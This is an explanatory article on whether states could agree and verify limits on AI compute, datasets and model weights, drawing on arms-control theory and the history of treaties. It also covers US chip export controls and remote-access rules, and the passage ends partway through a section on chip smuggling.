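# Arms control for AI: verifying limits on computing power, datasets and model sharing

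## Strategic stability, verification and the inputs of AI

Arms control is a practice in which states that might one day fight each other agree to restraints and check that each side complies. States have used it to limit nuclear missiles and to ban chemical and biological weapons. Researchers and some officials now ask whether it could also limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually mean limiting the computing power used to build an AI system, the data it learns from, or the finished system, which is a computer file and can change hands like any other. Judging whether rivals such as the United States and China could agree on such limits and check them requires both engineering knowledge and older ideas about why enemies cooperate.

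### Cooperation between enemies

Much of that thought goes back to *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. The book sets out three aims for arms control, which the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls canonical: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the cost and risk of preparing for war, and to limit the violence if war comes.

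Schelling and Halperin argued that the superpowers had strong reasons to cooperate in military matters, where their conflict was sharpest, because both could lose the same war. This claim was bolder then than it looks now. The political scientist Robert Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most Americans in the late 1950s treated disarmament and military policy as separate subjects, and that anyone who spoke of interests shared with the Soviet Union risked sounding "soft on Communism".

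Arms control does not require fewer weapons, trust or a treaty. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first printed in 1960, Schelling (2005) left open whether rivals should negotiate for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. He thought rivals might find agreement easier if they admitted their distrust, and noted that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. As he wrote, Washington and Moscow had both stopped testing nuclear weapons without a signed text or any right of inspection, and each would probably have resumed if the other had.

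### When fear makes striking first rational

Crisis stability means that neither rival gains by striking first when tension is high. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains how it can fail with the case of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same.

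In each cell of his payoff table, the first number is the value of the outcome to State A and the second is its value to State B.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A strikes | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both states prefer peace to any other outcome, including a successful surprise attack. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will strike. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5) to A, or 1 − 1.5*p*. Striking is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.5, since A gets nothing if both attack. At *p* = 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, while at *p* = 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, and above that A attacks even though it prefers peace.

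*p* can be high even if B is not aggressive, because it includes the chance that B's leaders act irrationally or that someone launches by mistake. Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear would build up gradually. He found that it does not when two calculating players both know these basic risks. Both wait until the risk from either side passes the threshold, and then both attack. He got a gradual spiral only by assuming that players shoot from nervousness and that each one's fright increases the other's.

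If a lone attacker gains *h* and the victim loses *h*, a state should wait as long as *p* stays below 1 − *h*. Lowering *h* from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. So a state can make itself safer by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a lock, the other should buy him one.

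Arms-race stability applies the same idea over years, and means that neither rival gains by racing to build more. Without it, states face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself leave others less secure, and they respond in kind. The logic of the table still holds if "strike" is replaced with "build". A state content with mutual restraint starts building once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be building in secret. Good evidence that the rival is holding back lowers *p* and keeps restraint rational.

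This works only while restraint is worth more than winning. Suppose the lone builder's prize is 2 instead of 0.5. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and both sides end up with 0 instead of 1. Knowing that the rival has held back makes matters worse, since building then brings the largest gain. Schelling also saw a way out of this problem. If the chance of catching the other side by surprise is only *Q*, a prize of 2 is worth 2*Q*, and restraint becomes attractive again once *Q* falls below one half. Early warning can therefore preserve a bargain by lowering *Q*, even when reassurance alone would fail.

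In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the same distinction to AI. If a lead in the most advanced systems is temporary, both Washington and Beijing may value warning of what the other is doing. If a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has little reason to allow monitoring. Much of the dispute over AI arms control depends on which of these is true, and inspection technology cannot resolve that question.

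Together the two conditions make up strategic stability, a concept that has critics. Jervis points out that a theory built on mutual fear suits 1914 better than 1939, when conciliation failed to stop an aggressor. The historian Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds a contradiction in Schelling's work. In July 1961, a few months after the book on arms control appeared, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on the Berlin crisis that treated limited nuclear strikes as moves in a "war of nerve", useful for the risk they conveyed. Gavin argues that states want things besides stability, and sometimes want to exploit danger. His objection doesn't change the arithmetic, but it means that a government may understand the table and still want its rival to be afraid.

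### Four questions for any verified limit

Verification means gathering evidence about compliance and judging whether that evidence is sufficient. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the work into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. In practice, a negotiator has to answer four questions.

A treaty has to define what its limit counts, using a unit that both sides can recognise. It often adds rules that make counting easier, such as an obligation to keep all restricted weapons at listed sites.

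States can observe each other using their own satellites, radars and electronic sensors, known as national technical means, which they would run with or without a treaty. On-site inspections and data exchanges need the host's consent, and they may reveal more than the host wants to show.

Under the American standard, as Woolf describes it, a treaty is "effectively verifiable" if the United States can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Small violations may go undetected, but the standard is meant to guard against breakout, a quick move from compliance to a forbidden capability before others can react. This is hard to do for AI because a finished model is so easy to copy. Daley observes that a regime that detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning.

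Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state that expects to gain even if caught. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that if the injured state merely restores the military balance that would have existed without the treaty, the violator has risked nothing, a bet Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence needs a response that leaves the violator worse off, so the injured state must be ready to spend more on defence and accept a more intense arms race. Iklé doubted that democracies would often do this.

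Someone has to interpret the evidence before anyone can respond to it. Woolf calls this step political, since treaty texts have gaps and the data almost always leave some doubt. Many governments have avoided the problem, as Wan, Tefera and colleagues found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. Nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements they examined from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight of any kind.

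### What goes into a large model

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that people wrote. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms, and computing power, or "compute". Skilled people supply and combine them.

Developers begin with a network of simple mathematical units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. They gather a dataset, often an enormous body of text from the internet, and load it into a data centre where thousands of specialised chips work together. In simplified terms, each training step for a language model involves the chips taking a stretch of text, calculating the model's prediction of what comes next, comparing that with the real continuation, and shifting every weight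 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words and word fragments. Engineers measure the total computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

Developers then refine the model in further rounds of training, called post-training, using human feedback or practice on particular tasks. Post-training accounts for a growing share of recent gains, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment.

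Training a model produces a file of weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, a process called inference, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training. If the developer publishes the file, anyone can download it, and the model is called open-weight. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner of a stolen model may not notice the theft.

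For arms control the differences between chips, data and weights matter more than their shared purpose.

| | Compute | Datasets | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or digital | Physical: chips, buildings, power supply | Digital | Digital |
| Scarce or abundant | Scarce at the high end | Mostly abundant, with some rare specialised collections | Scarce while a few developers hold them, abundant after release |
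| Used up or copyable | An hour on a chip serves one job and is gone | Copyable at almost no cost | Copyable at almost no cost |
| Visible or hidden | Large clusters visible, small ones easier to hide | Hidden | Hidden |

Sastry and colleagues scored the inputs in a similar way. Compute scored high on all four of their measures: how easily outsiders can detect it, deny it to others and quantify it, and how few suppliers control it. Data and trained models both scored low on detection and only medium on denial. The United States met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, because an idea cannot be recalled once it has spread. Trained models did score high for concentration of supply, however. Before release, a government that wants to control model weights has only a handful of developers to deal with, but afterwards it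 may have to deal with users anywhere in the world.

### Why proposals start with compute

The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated enough to monitor. According to Sastry and colleagues, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, the Dutch company ASML made all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. They cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. These figures are ageing and the market may become less concentrated, but a large training run still needs many chips and a lot of electricity and cooling.

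Limits on computing power also have an advantage in timing. Daley calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event that can produce evidence before the model is complete. A dataset or a file of weights gives an outside observer no comparable evidence.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a developer's case that its system is safe. The science is too immature for that, so the report uses as a stand-in a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

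A threshold of this kind has the advantage that anyone can do the sums:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use)

Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a common unit when they add up different chips ("H100-equivalents"), can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes 40% use. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and 10,000 of them deliver 4 × 10^18. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

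The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A run of that size would take 289 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. A violator with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years. The strongest practical argument for compute limits is that a secret cluster would have to be large to finish such a run quickly.

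The inputs to the formula are less certain than they look. If the share of the chips' capacity in use rises from 40% to 50%, the 29 days become 23, so an inspector who knows the number of chips still has to allow for how well the other side runs them. Progress in algorithms is a bigger problem. If a new method reaches the same ability with a quarter of the compute, the 10,000 chips finish in about a week and the run uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer gets the capability while staying well below a limit of 10^25.

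Developers can also gain capabilities without a large training run. Sastry and colleagues warn that some narrow models could be dangerous even with little compute, and Daley notes that a finished model can gain new abilities when it spends more computation on reasoning at the time of use. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer reproduce abilities from someone else's model. Daley concludes that training compute is a defensible thing to verify in the near term, provided the parties expect to revise what they measure as the technology changes.

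## What nuclear, chemical and biological treaties could verify

Governments have agreed on verified limits for missiles, plutonium and nerve agents, but have failed to do so for biological weapons. This is largely because of differences in what inspectors could see and what unrelated information inspections would have exposed.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell a small underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The US government held that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. A ban on all testing therefore seemed to require foreign teams to visit the site of a suspicious tremor and look for signs of a test, such as drilling or radioactive gas.

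The two sides negotiated for years over the number of inspections. In August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three a year against an American figure of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association. President Kennedy replied that the United States had reduced its figure from 12–20 to 8–10, and that he had hoped the Soviet Union would raise its figure of two or three in response. By February 1963 the American figure was seven. A US–British memorandum of 1 April proposed seven inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history at the LBJ Library (2025).

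Seismology alone could not settle how many inspections a test ban needed. Suppose instruments record 70 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of them are secret tests, and a visit always shows whether a tremor was a test. Three visits to tremors picked at random would catch at least one test about 37% of the time, and seven visits about 68%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, while a state that risked only one test would be much less likely to be caught. Whether 37% is enough depends on how much a government fears an undetected test. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

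On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that he would permit no inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The treaty signed three weeks later banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. It still allowed underground tests, which the parties could not check in this way. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons.

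### Counting warheads and weighing plutonium

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Every six months the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with identification numbers, and they notified each other when any of these moved. Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, the hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which had soft covers to hide their design. This is called managed access, in which the host may shield secrets unrelated to compliance.

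Such an inspection tests whether the declared list is accurate. To find missiles that were not on the list, the two countries had to rely mainly on satellites, which was feasible because silos and submarines are large and hard to move out of sight. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could still check the other's compliance on site. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, it contained the last binding transparency rules for the two countries' strategic nuclear forces.

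The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a harder task, since the plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make the core of a bomb. Its inspectors cannot observe what a state intends, so they account for its nuclear material. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a state might make one nuclear explosive, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also sets how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, which is within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

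The accounting follows a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount inspectors measure is rarely zero, because every measurement has an error. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, and take measurements more often than once a year.

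None of this helps with an undeclared plant. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount. The agency then inspected and found a breach, but it cannot punish one. It reports to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### Chemical plants and fermenters

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watch members destroy their declared stockpiles. The convention also covers commercial plants, because industry uses many chemicals that could go into a weapon. It sorts chemicals by how directly they could be used in weapons and how widely industry needs them. Plant operators report what they make through their governments, and inspectors visit to check that the plants match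 the declarations.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice and the accused state cannot refuse it. NDU Press (2018) describes a weaker power, in which three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can block the request and the accused country can still refuse. The two accounts are consistent if refusal breaks the treaty but inspectors cannot force their way in. No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2018, which NDU Press attributes to these obstacles. An accuser might also worry that an inspection that found nothing would make a guilty government look innocent. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member, and the other members' main response was to suspend some of its rights.

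The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. Members consult one another and report on their own activities. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed. An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 had been a clue, but Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, explains that remote sensors could not show what was inside a laboratory. The outbreak remained unexplained until relations improved and Soviet information became easier to obtain.

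Inspections might not have caught the programme either. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons work for years after the 1991 Gulf War, while UN inspectors were in the country, and the truth came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, as Daley points out, and the building around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The United States rejected a proposed verification system for the convention in 2001, partly to protect such secrets. Disputes over biodefence and export controls also hindered agreement.

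### When a deal is possible

Political scientists have tried to explain this uneven record. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle. If two rivals would both save money by not arming, and one can always prove its restraint by letting the other look around, fear of secret cheating should not prevent a deal. Their answer is that looking around reveals too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires a level of openness that satisfies two limits at once:

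least openness that deters cheating ≤ agreed openness ≤ most openness that is safe for the inspected state

The lower limit comes from a cheat's calculation. In each period, a state that arms in secret has a chance λ of finishing. If it does not finish, its rival notices with probability τ. The attempt costs *k*, success is worth *G* more than getting caught, and the deal creates a surplus *S*, which is the most that the inspecting state can offer as a reward for honesty. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the state stays honest if

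[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward it can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *S* = 2, *G* = 10 and *k* = 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the rival must notice at least a third of attempts. If λ rises to 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the rival must notice 88% of them. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which formalizes the worry about breakout.

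The upper limit is the point at which the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the bargain, because seeing more improves its prospects in a war or an arms race. Suppose the inspected state is safe only while τ stays below 0.6. A deal is then possible for the slower weapon but not for the faster one. If a state's own satellites and spies already reach the lower limit, inspectors are unnecessary. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without them because no government could build a battleship in secret.

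Coe and Vaynman test the condition on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites were not enough to verify the ban because the missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed that inspectors monitor a single production site, using a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned but revealed nothing about the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the treaty followed. The case supports the condition, but it also shows that the limits can change. Engineers shifted one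 of them and the Politburo shifted the other by changing its mind, which makes the theory easier to apply to a finished negotiation than to a future one.

Fear of spying only partly explains why the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the air on its own, so a ban on those needed no inspectors, and the parties signed one. Checking for underground tests required visits. The Soviet view, as summarized by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, was that checking military activity without disarmament was "tantamount to espionage". But Khrushchev had been willing to allow three visits a year, and it is hard to believe that the seven Washington wanted would have exposed anything decisive.

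In Iraq the same trade-off contributed to a war. The country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at the presidential palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work and also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to bring down his government, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons work left to hide. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that the weapons programmes were continuing.

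### Telling military from civilian use

Some technologies make both limits harder to satisfy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rate weapons technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how engineers develop it, where users deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is poor, and that access reveals more when integration is high. The study covers 24 technologies and counts some of them twice because they changed over time, which makes 29 cases.

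| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

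Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". Of its five cases, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification. They argue that states could tolerate nuclear inspections because nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of a country's forces. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, its officials worried about industrial espionage within the nuclear industry but raised no concern about the country's other defences.

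A technology's military and civilian uses can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. The superpowers concluded SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead credit the diverging designs, which let US intelligence distinguish missiles from space rockets in a 1971 estimate. Both changes probably helped. In space technology, the two uses became harder to tell apart, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

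Vaynman and Volpe expect AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. But they studied weapons and weapon platforms and left out components such as microprocessors, so they did not rate AI's inputs individually.

A large data centre is easy to find, but nobody outside can tell whether its chips are training a chatbot or a targeting system, and the operator can switch between the two without altering the building. The same cluster may serve companies and intelligence agencies. A ban on military training runs would therefore fall in the dead zone. A cap on the size of all training runs would be easier to verify, because inspectors would have to judge only a run's size and could ignore its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell a lorry from an army truck, but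 the economy would have lost its lorries. A compute cap would likewise rule out some civilian AI. It would move data centres towards the cell that holds warships and aircraft, where the main difficulty is protecting secrets.

Most datasets are very hard to control by treaty, because ordinary text and images are used for both civilian and military purposes and look the same in either case. A specialised collection, such as measurements of dangerous pathogens, is more like nuclear material, in that few people need it and it can be used for peaceful or hostile purposes. But the IAEA checks for missing nuclear material by comparing recorded stocks with measured ones, and this method would not detect stolen data because copying a file leaves the original in place.

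Limits on model weights are the hardest to verify. Nobody can tell a model's purpose by reading its weights, and a developer can retrain a civilian model for military use. The same weights may run both commercial products and government systems, and an inspector with full access could copy the entire model. For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on conduct instead of limits on possession, and accept that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

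### Who decides what is adequate

Politics better explains the gap between three and seven inspections. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that judging whether a rival is cooperating is a political problem in its own right. Countries reach agreement when the key players at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable verification will not have too many drawbacks. Opponents can block a treaty by demanding more verification than the other side will allow.

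Opponents of a test ban could point to real uncertainty, because a state can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley explains that opponents assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it was to do unnoticed. A later article with nearly the same title as Gallagher's study, *The politics of verification* (1993), goes further and argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties and then called them a fatal flaw. It concludes that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several US administrations to face the question of a ban itself.

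The American standard of effective verification also became stricter. In the 1980s the negotiator Paul Nitze applied it only to militarily significant violations. Secretary of State James Baker later added that monitors should also detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. A stricter standard is not always a pretext, though. Demanding strict verification of the biological weapons ban in 1972 would have seemed obstructive, but events over the next twenty years would have justified it.

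Joint technical work can limit such disputes. At an event recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a former American negotiator recalled that the superpowers tested verification methods together, an approach he called "try before buy". After the joint tests, the US Senate unanimously approved two nuclear testing treaties that had gone unratified for more than a decade. He credited the verification, although the Cold War was also ending by then.

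The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts even earlier in the process, in 1976, when no comprehensive test ban was in sight. Its seismologists spent two decades developing a worldwide monitoring system and testing it with real data, and negotiators built the group's concepts into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley proposes something similar for AI, on a much shorter timetable, partly because he thinks the problems of monitoring AI make one another worse. The Geneva group gave diplomats a system they could use, but the treaty is still not in force, and several major powers, including the United States, have not ratified it.

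### Fewer verified agreements

New treaties with independent verification have become rare. Two studies from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, both from a two-day research event in April 2026, try to measure the change. In one of them, Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body can check compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, at the third they can only consult one another, and at the lowest there is no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements at the top level in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

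The definition does not match the researchers' examples. They list SALT, INF and START as verified agreements, but in those treaties the superpowers checked each other, and SALT had no inspectors. The exact count therefore depends on how they applied the label, though that can hardly explain a fall from 17 to zero. The count also covers only new agreements. The IAEA and the OPCW still inspect under older ones, and the number of new agreements may have fallen partly because the treaties easiest to verify already existed.

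The other study, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), examines whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. It gives 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight, followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover. The independence of inspectors and provisions on national technical means carry less. START I scores 59, New START 57, INF 54, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 49 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Agreements on high-risk weapons average 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, but there are large exceptions, which the study attributes to the politics of each negotiation. The highest scores went mostly to treaties between Washington and Moscow, which had equal power to insist on access.

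These scores are a rough guide at best. The researchers chose the weights, and their online tool lets users change them and see how the ranking changes. The Antarctic Treaty, which lets members' observers enter any station at any time, scores 17, slightly below a biological weapons ban that has no inspectors. For AI, the researchers expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to models or training data.

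Wan and colleagues say that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable. Vaynman instead argues in her new book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement between adversaries possible. The INF talks fit her account better, since they succeeded under a new Soviet leader while both sides still feared cheating. If she is right, such opportunities will be brief and hard to predict, and governments will need people who are ready to use them. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, warns that the long stall in arms control may leave future negotiators without the necessary skills.

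## Chip export controls and tracking where chips are

No government has yet agreed with a rival to limit computing power. The largest restriction in force is the United States' unilateral control of advanced AI chip exports to China and other countries. This is not arms control, because China has not agreed to it and the United States has not accepted limits in return. But officials enforcing it must work out how many chips exist, where they are and who is using them, as they would under any negotiated limit.

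### From refusal to licensed sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, introduced its chip rules in October 2022. They applied mainly to China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the US government can restrict what a Taiwanese plant makes for Nvidia.

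In late 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo and said it would normally refuse applications. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that BIS also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those countries. Otherwise a Chinese firm could have ordered chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. Exporters became unsure about this requirement after BIS decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that it still applied.

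Nvidia kept selling to China by designing slower chips that stayed within the limits on processing speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million of one such chip, the H20, before sales stopped in April 2025. Together, these had only as much training power as about 224,000 H100s. But an H20 is arguably better than an H100 for running finished models, because that work depends heavily on fast memory, which the limits did not cover.

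In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory, with the United States taking 25% of the revenue. BIS then began judging applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that, in effect, the chips must enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff before they go on to China. A government can relax its own export rules without anyone else's agreement, so neither side can rely on them as it could on a treaty.

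### Renting chips in other countries

A company in Shanghai can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, without bringing them into China. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). US prosecutors are also examining whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips into China, which the company denies (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

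The Commerce Department tried to close this route with an interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 while the public could still comment on it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips knowing that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to supply a significant amount of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A licence is also required if the operator takes on such customers after buying the chips. Operators that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

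"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their full speed, 750 H100s would need just over a year for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years for one of 10^26.

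The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs for the largest models. BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be little use for one large training run but would work for running finished models.

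The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show users. This exemption may be hard to enforce because BIS would have to rely largely on what the operator and its customer say the chips are doing.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These countries are not under an arms embargo, but BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The controls began as a restriction on China, but they now depend on the behaviour of other governments, which had no say in them. BIS says it may impose import restrictions and other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

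### How many chips get through

A long supply chain helps smugglers. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that most American-designed chips are made in foreign factories and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. Any of these businesses can divert them. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found signs in Chinese government records and Asian trade data that restricted chips were reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

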